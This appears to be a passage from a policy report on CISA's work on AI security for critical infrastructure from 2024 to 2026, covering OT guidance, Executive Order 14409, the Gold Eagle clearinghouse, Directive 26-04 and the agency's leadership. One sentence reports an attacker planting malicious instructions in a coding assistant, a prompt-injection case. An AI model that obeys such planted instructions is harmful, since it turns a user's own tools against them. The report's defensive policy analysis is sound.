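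The division of responsibilities is useful because a company that buys AI and its supplier can each easily assume that the other has dealt with a danger. However, CISA officials told GAO that the framework covered the impact of a risk but not its likelihood. GAO had found the same gap in the sector assessments.

On January 20, 2025, the Trump administration ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees. The Board had lasted less than nine months.

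### AI that controls equipment

CISA continued to write guidance for infrastructure after the order was no longer in effect. In December 2025 it published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. Errors in these systems can injure people, and much of the equipment is old or has to respond within strict time limits.

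Companies typically use predictive models close to the equipment, for example to spot a machine that is about to fail, and large language models in their business offices. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can make up plausible but false information.

The guidance has four principles, which a hypothetical water utility can illustrate. The utility serves 60,000 people and wants a machine learning model to adjust its pumps so that its storage tank fills when electricity is cheap.

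The first principle is to understand AI, so the utility would start by working out how the model could fail. For example, a model trained on older data might let the tank run low if a new housing development changes the demand for water. The utility would agree with the supplier on who handles which problems. It would also have its operators keep practicing running the pumps by hand, and teach them to check the model's output against a separate pressure gauge.

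Next, the utility would consider whether AI suits the job, since a simple timer might achieve most of the saving. If a timer would not be enough, managers would set a target, such as a 10% cut in the electricity bill with no loss of pressure. They would ask the supplier for a software bill of materials (SBOM), limit how the supplier could use the utility's data, and insist on being able to turn the AI off.

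The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems a standing connection back in. That works for a model that only gives advice, but a model that adjusts pumps has to send commands back into the network. In that case, the utility could run the model on site or have an operator enter each recommendation.

The third principle covers governance and testing. A senior manager would take responsibility for the project and involve pump engineers and security staff. The team would test the model on a simulated network, then on realistic equipment that does not supply customers, and only then on the live system.

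Finally, the utility would build in oversight and failsafes. An operator would approve important changes. The ordinary controller would reject any command that would lower the tank below a safe level, and would take over if the model failed. Logs would distinguish the model's commands from those of people and other machines, and the emergency plan would include steps for bypassing the model.

The agencies also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. If the utility's model checked for pump faults every 15 minutes, it would make about 35,000 checks a year, and a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 350 false alarms. With ten real faults a year, operators would see about 35 false alarms for every real one and might start to ignore every alarm.

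The advice is detailed and sensible, but a small utility may not have the engineers or test equipment to follow it. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly for office systems, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (*Load-Bearing*, 2026) compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still have. They argue that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks, and that fixing the problems later will cost far more.

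### Rehearsing an AI incident

In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its group for working with companies on cyber threats. Participants talked through their response to an imaginary AI security incident. Microsoft hosted the first exercise in Virginia on June 13, and CISA describes it as the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Participants explored how responding to an attack on an AI system differs from responding to other cyberattacks. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, hosted the second in San Francisco in September, using a scenario set at a financial company. About 150 people from US agencies, companies and foreign governments took part in the two exercises.

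The main lesson was that companies and agencies needed to agree in advance on what to tell each other. CISA began a guide with the first exercise, refined it with the second, and published it in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It asks companies to report suspicious activity as well as confirmed incidents and vulnerabilities. It also asks them to describe how they found the problem, which models or systems it affects, what the attacker did, and what has helped. Companies send their reports to CISA through JCDC, and CISA can pass useful information to other agencies, companies and allied governments.

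Companies can label a report to limit how widely CISA shares it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also gives them legal protection if they share technical information about a threat or defense for a security purpose and remove unrelated personal details. The law exempts the information from public records requests and limits how regulators can use it against the company. These protections lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress restored them that November.

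The law was designed for cyber threats, so it may not protect a company that reports a dangerous model failure that no attacker caused. That leaves a gap in information sharing about design failures, even though the April 2024 guidelines treat them as a main category of risk.

### The 2024 elections

The voter registration databases, voting systems and polling places used in elections are also critical infrastructure. In January 2024 CISA warned election officials that generative AI would probably make existing threats worse without creating new ones. Attackers could produce fake videos more cheaply, write more convincing phishing emails, or clone an official's voice to give voters false information. The same month, robocalls imitating Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.

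After Election Day, Easterly said CISA had seen no evidence of malicious activity with a material impact on the security or integrity of election infrastructure. There had been plenty of disinformation, however, and CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had blamed Russian influence operations for fake videos, including one of a supposed Haitian immigrant who claimed to have voted several times in Georgia. Such a video can be made without AI, using only a camera and an actor. The outcome fits CISA's forecast, but Easterly's statement was about election systems and did not address how many voters believed the disinformation.

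CISA, the NSA and the FBI had already published advice on deepfakes in September 2023. They told organizations to verify the identity of people on live calls, protect senior staff whom attackers might imitate, and rehearse their response. They also discussed industry work on recording where media comes from, such as content credentials, which attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. An election office could use these credentials to help people recognize its genuine videos, but a missing credential is weak evidence of a fake because many genuine files have none.

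### Should AI be a sector of its own?

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed treating the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure. Its report, *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), asks the president to create a new sector covering AI developers, data centers, specialized chips and the services that deliver AI to customers. The sector would have its own risk management agency, and its companies would come under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The report's recommendations do not name the agency, but in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, co-author Jessica Maksimov said CISA made the most sense. CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross between them.

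Americans for Responsible Innovation applies four tests that CISA developed for proposed sectors. The organizations in a sector must provide a common function, and disrupting them must do severe damage to the country. Existing rules must be inadequate, and the sector must stand to gain from federal coordination. The group argues that AI passes all four, mainly because many services rely on models from a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model could spread widely. In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar case for data centers, arguing that without a designation no federal agency is responsible for leading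 the response to an attack on them.

Designation would also give companies access to federal help, often free, including threat intelligence and support after an attack. But in 2024 the Biden administration declined to create a sector for space systems, partly because they were already part of so many other sectors. The same objection applies to AI, and the group's own evidence that AI is spreading through finance, energy and government strengthens it. The group replies that space already had regulators, while AI has no comparable authority.

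Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expects agencies to fight over who leads, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have become prominent in AI policy. He also told CyberScoop that under ANCHOR-CI, a DHS program introduced in July 2026, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, a co-author of *Load-Bearing* who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and data center operators will eventually receive a designation. But he warned against simply copying the 16 existing sectors, which he said were "all over the place" in how they functioned.

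Another objection concerns civil liberties. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that sources expect a designation to increase surveillance of people who criticize AI companies, by making it easier for those companies and law enforcement to exchange information. The August proposal is narrower and calls for intelligence assessments of threats to the sector that agencies could share with industry. But those assessments could include protests at data centers, so any designation should make clear that lawful protest is not a threat.

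The case for protecting major AI companies is stronger than the case for creating a new AI sector. CISA already leads the information technology sector and could add these companies to it without waiting for the president. A separate sector would be worth creating if it came with specialists in threats such as data poisoning and the theft of model weights, and with the authority to set mandatory security standards, but designation alone would provide neither.

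## What has CISA been asked to do on AI since January 2025, and does it have the means?

On January 16, 2025, four days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity. Its AI section called for a trial of AI for defending energy companies, a Pentagon program to use advanced models in cyber defense, and research on subjects such as the security of AI-written code. It also directed DHS, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to handle flaws in AI systems through the processes they already used for other software flaws. That instruction mattered most to CISA, and it matched the agency's argument that AI is software.

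President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, which ended the requirement for yearly sector risk assessments. On June 6 he amended Order 14144, cutting the energy trial, the Pentagon program and the list of research subjects. The amended order kept the instruction on AI flaws, with a new deadline of November 1, 2025, and a requirement to open existing cyber defense data to academic researchers. Agencies manage flaws internally, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this work DHS has done.

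The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added to CISA's work by calling for guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities, according to CNAS (2026), a national security think tank. The plan also called for changes to CISA's incident response playbooks so that security chiefs would consult their agencies' chief AI officers. It proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), like the ones other industries already run. DHS was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

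CISA has delivered some of the guidance. After the plan, it published advice on AI in operational technology and on AI agents, although both documents focus more on adopting AI safely than on responding to a newly found flaw in a model. Progress on the AI-ISAC has been slower. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). DHS has apparently not launched the center since.

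IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing center, argued against a new one in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that position, but a bank hit by an AI-assisted attack can already warn others through the banking center, and a second center might leave the bank unsure where to report. The case for a new center is stronger for AI developers, whose problems, such as stolen model weights, do not belong to any one customer's industry.

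### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, as the government prepared for models such as Anthropic's Mythos to make cyberattacks much easier. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives CISA a role in five main tasks.

| Task | Who leads | CISA's part | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
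| Strengthen the defenses of civilian federal agencies | DHS, through CISA | Issue binding operational directives and guidance | July 2 | CISA issued Directive 26-04 on June 10 |
| Help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools, including advanced AI | DHS, through CISA | Issue directives and guidance, and expand services | July 2 | CISA announced access for federal agencies; the benefit to small operators is unclear |
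| Create a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | Advise Treasury | July 2 | The White House announced it on July 14 |
| Build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Help build the test and advise on the threshold | August 1 | The test and threshold are classified |
| Design a voluntary system for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Help design it | August 1 | The White House said it was complete but did not publish it |

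The last two tasks are part of the same process. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model, meaning that its cyber abilities pass the threshold set by the classified test. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and others. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Infrastructure companies, for example, could then use the model to find and fix their own flaws before attackers get a similar model. The order does not allow the government to use this process to impose a mandatory licensing requirement.

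The Next Web reported that a White House official said on August 3 that the system had been ready by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies met officials the next day to review it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the version they reviewed the current draft, so it may not have been final. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished in September.

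Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The test itself is reasonably kept secret, since it could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. But the official told reporters that the wider framework was not classified. Keeping the framework private makes it harder for utilities and hospitals, which CISA is supposed to help, to learn how to become trusted partners.

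The government also has stronger means of influence than the voluntary system. In June it applied export controls that effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and it worked with the company on security before both returned.

### The clearinghouse

The vulnerability clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, started on schedule or slightly late. In *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates dates the announcement to July 14, 12 days after the deadline, but the clearinghouse was already receiving reports by then.

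Gold Eagle is meant to deal with duplicate and unverified findings of software flaws, a problem that AI has made worse. For example, two companies might use AI models to scan the same open-source program and both find the same flaw, along with 50 others that may not be real. Gold Eagle's staff would stop the duplicate scanning and check which flaws are real. Engineers from government and industry would then decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the system for receiving reports, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. At the launch, officials were still working out how to send details of unfixed flaws to the right people without leaking them to attackers.

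The White House (2026) promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no figures for flaws received or repaired. The Treasury Department houses Gold Eagle, and CISA supports it. This is odd because CISA already runs the KEV catalog and a process for disclosing flaws. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, published before Trump signed the order, describes the change as a shift away from CISA's central role in identifying and warning about flaws.

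Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information. An official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law expired in September. The law was still in force in November but was due to expire in December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

### Directive 26-04: fixing the worst flaws in three days

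CISA issued its main directive under the order within eight days. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 updates and combines two earlier ones, including the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalog. Civilian agencies now have to ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
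- Would a successful attack give control of the system?

The more of these conditions a flaw meets, the sooner the agency must fix it. If it meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether someone has already broken in, because installing an update does not remove an intruder who got in earlier. This would apply, for example, if criminals were using an automated tool to take over the type of gateway that an agency's employees use to log in from home. The agency would have more time to fix a flaw in a computer that attackers cannot reach from the internet.

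CISA (2026) told subscribers that it made the change because AI may shorten the time between the release of a software update and the first attacks on systems that lack it. Attackers can learn from an update what flaw it fixes, and AI can help them build a working attack. Two CISA officials, Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, added that AI was greatly increasing the number of flaws people find. They cited Verizon's finding that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

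Agencies cannot fix everything in three days, so the directive also lets them postpone less urgent fixes. At one large agency CISA studied, 1% of vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, Butera said in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The other 39% fell in between.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. CISA's figures are compatible with his doubt. Its example covers only one agency, and if the same 1% applied to an agency with 20,000 open vulnerabilities, 200 would fall in the three-day group. The share may also grow, because AI could make more attacks fully automatic.

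Sorting flaws by risk is still much better than treating them all as equally urgent. Agencies have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the deadlines, so it is too early to know whether Beardsley is right.

### Staff, money and access to Mythos

CISA has taken on this work despite losing more than 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, to buyouts, layoffs and budget cuts since the start of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that key experts in AI security were among those who left. Lisa Einstein, the agency's first Chief AI Officer, left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her as of May 2026. But Spring, who helped write CISA's early papers on AI security, was still at the agency and explained the new directive.

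CISA was not among the federal agencies that first got access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios. Weeks later, Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to help rural hospitals and community banks get access to such models. CISA had Mythos by July, but the delay left the main civilian cyber agency behind others while it was supposed to be advising on the threat.

The administration's plans for CISA's size have been inconsistent. Its budget proposal for the next fiscal year would cut up to $707 million and 766 full-time jobs. But by May, Andersen, who had become acting director, was telling employees that CISA would hire more than 300 people. By November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance and at least 600 more hires were planned, according to Sabin (2026), in *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era*.

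If all of these people arrive, they will roughly match the number who left, but they will not immediately replace the lost experience or the working relationships that lead a company to call CISA during an attack. One industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to contact.

The new staff will also have different skills. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that Andersen wants general infrastructure experts who "can pivot from day to day", not advisers who focus on one sector. That makes sense for a small agency that handles a different emergency each week. It suits AI in infrastructure less well, because someone has to know how a water plant works to judge whether a model can safely adjust its pumps.

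### Leadership

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after a long wait in the Senate.

Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director for much of this period, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were marked "for official use only", meaning sensitive but not classified. DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception soon after joining CISA. The uploads set off automatic security alerts, and DHS officials reviewed whether they had done any harm, but the outcome is not public. CISA said that he had permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place, and that his use was short-term and limited. It also said he last used it in mid-July 2025, while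 Politico's sources placed the alerts in August. Even with permission, he set a poor example as head of an agency that tells others to control where their data goes.

Andersen took over in February 2026 and has support from both parties. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, credited him with bringing "much-needed stability" after a year of "chaos and incompetent leadership", according to Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*. The committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said he would gladly support Andersen's nomination. But federal law generally limits acting officials to 210 days, and his time was running out by early November. Mark Montgomery, a cyber policy expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said choosing any nominee would probably stop the 210-day count.

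On November 9 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analytics company Palantir. At his Senate hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised to study the gaps left by the cuts and report back (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He wanted to give defenders better tools, including AI, but would not say that CISA needed a larger budget. "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," he said, adding that he would ask for more if his analysis supported it. Wanting an analysis first is reasonable, but his answer gave senators little idea of what he would do with an agency that had lost a third of its staff.

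Much of the hearing was about January 6, 2021. LoSapio denied that the Capitol was attacked that day, and Senator Richard Blumenthal told him that he was disqualified. *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Democrat Ron Wyden and Republican Thom Tillis then planned to place holds on the nomination. A hold is an objection that can delay a vote but not permanently block it. Delay matters here because Democrats take control of the Senate in January. The committee had expected to vote after Thanksgiving but apparently had not done so by early December.

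### Is CISA being sidelined?

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is vice chair.

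CISA was missing from the announcement of the task force. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was still absent from public discussion of the group a month later, and that experts warned the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. CISA may be contributing privately. But at their November 12 meeting, members discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks, which is very close to work Congress and CISA have been doing for years.

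CISA's new strategy, published in October, emphasizes supply-chain security and mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). AI may have become less of a priority, or the strategy may reflect the view that AI is ordinary software and needs no separate program. Either way, the strategy is a weak replacement for the 2023 Roadmap, which at least listed what CISA intended to do about AI.

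Critics had called the agency sidelined well before October. In a May Axios report, one industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said it lacked the "bench strength" to advise the White House as it once would have. Suzanne Spaulding, who led CISA's predecessor at DHS, said the agency should be helping to write the government's plan instead of waiting for orders. After Trump signed the June order, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned giving part of the classified testing to an agency "in tatters".

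Andersen answered that anyone could search the order for CISA's name and "see us all over that executive order". He expected the agency to help AI developers secure their models, use AI to defend networks, and advise companies and states on managing AI. He has a point, and since then CISA has quickly issued Directive 26-04 and led the October guidance on AI test environments with the NSA. But the number of mentions is a poor measure of its authority. Under the order, CISA mainly leads in protecting civilian agencies and helping others get security tools. Treasury runs the clearinghouse, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

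Some experts doubted that CISA was effective at protecting infrastructure even before the cuts, so more staff would not resolve every doubt about the agency. CISA can write a directive with a small team and require federal agencies to comply, but it needs many more people to help thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities use AI to find their security flaws and then repair them. Those organizations also have to want the help.
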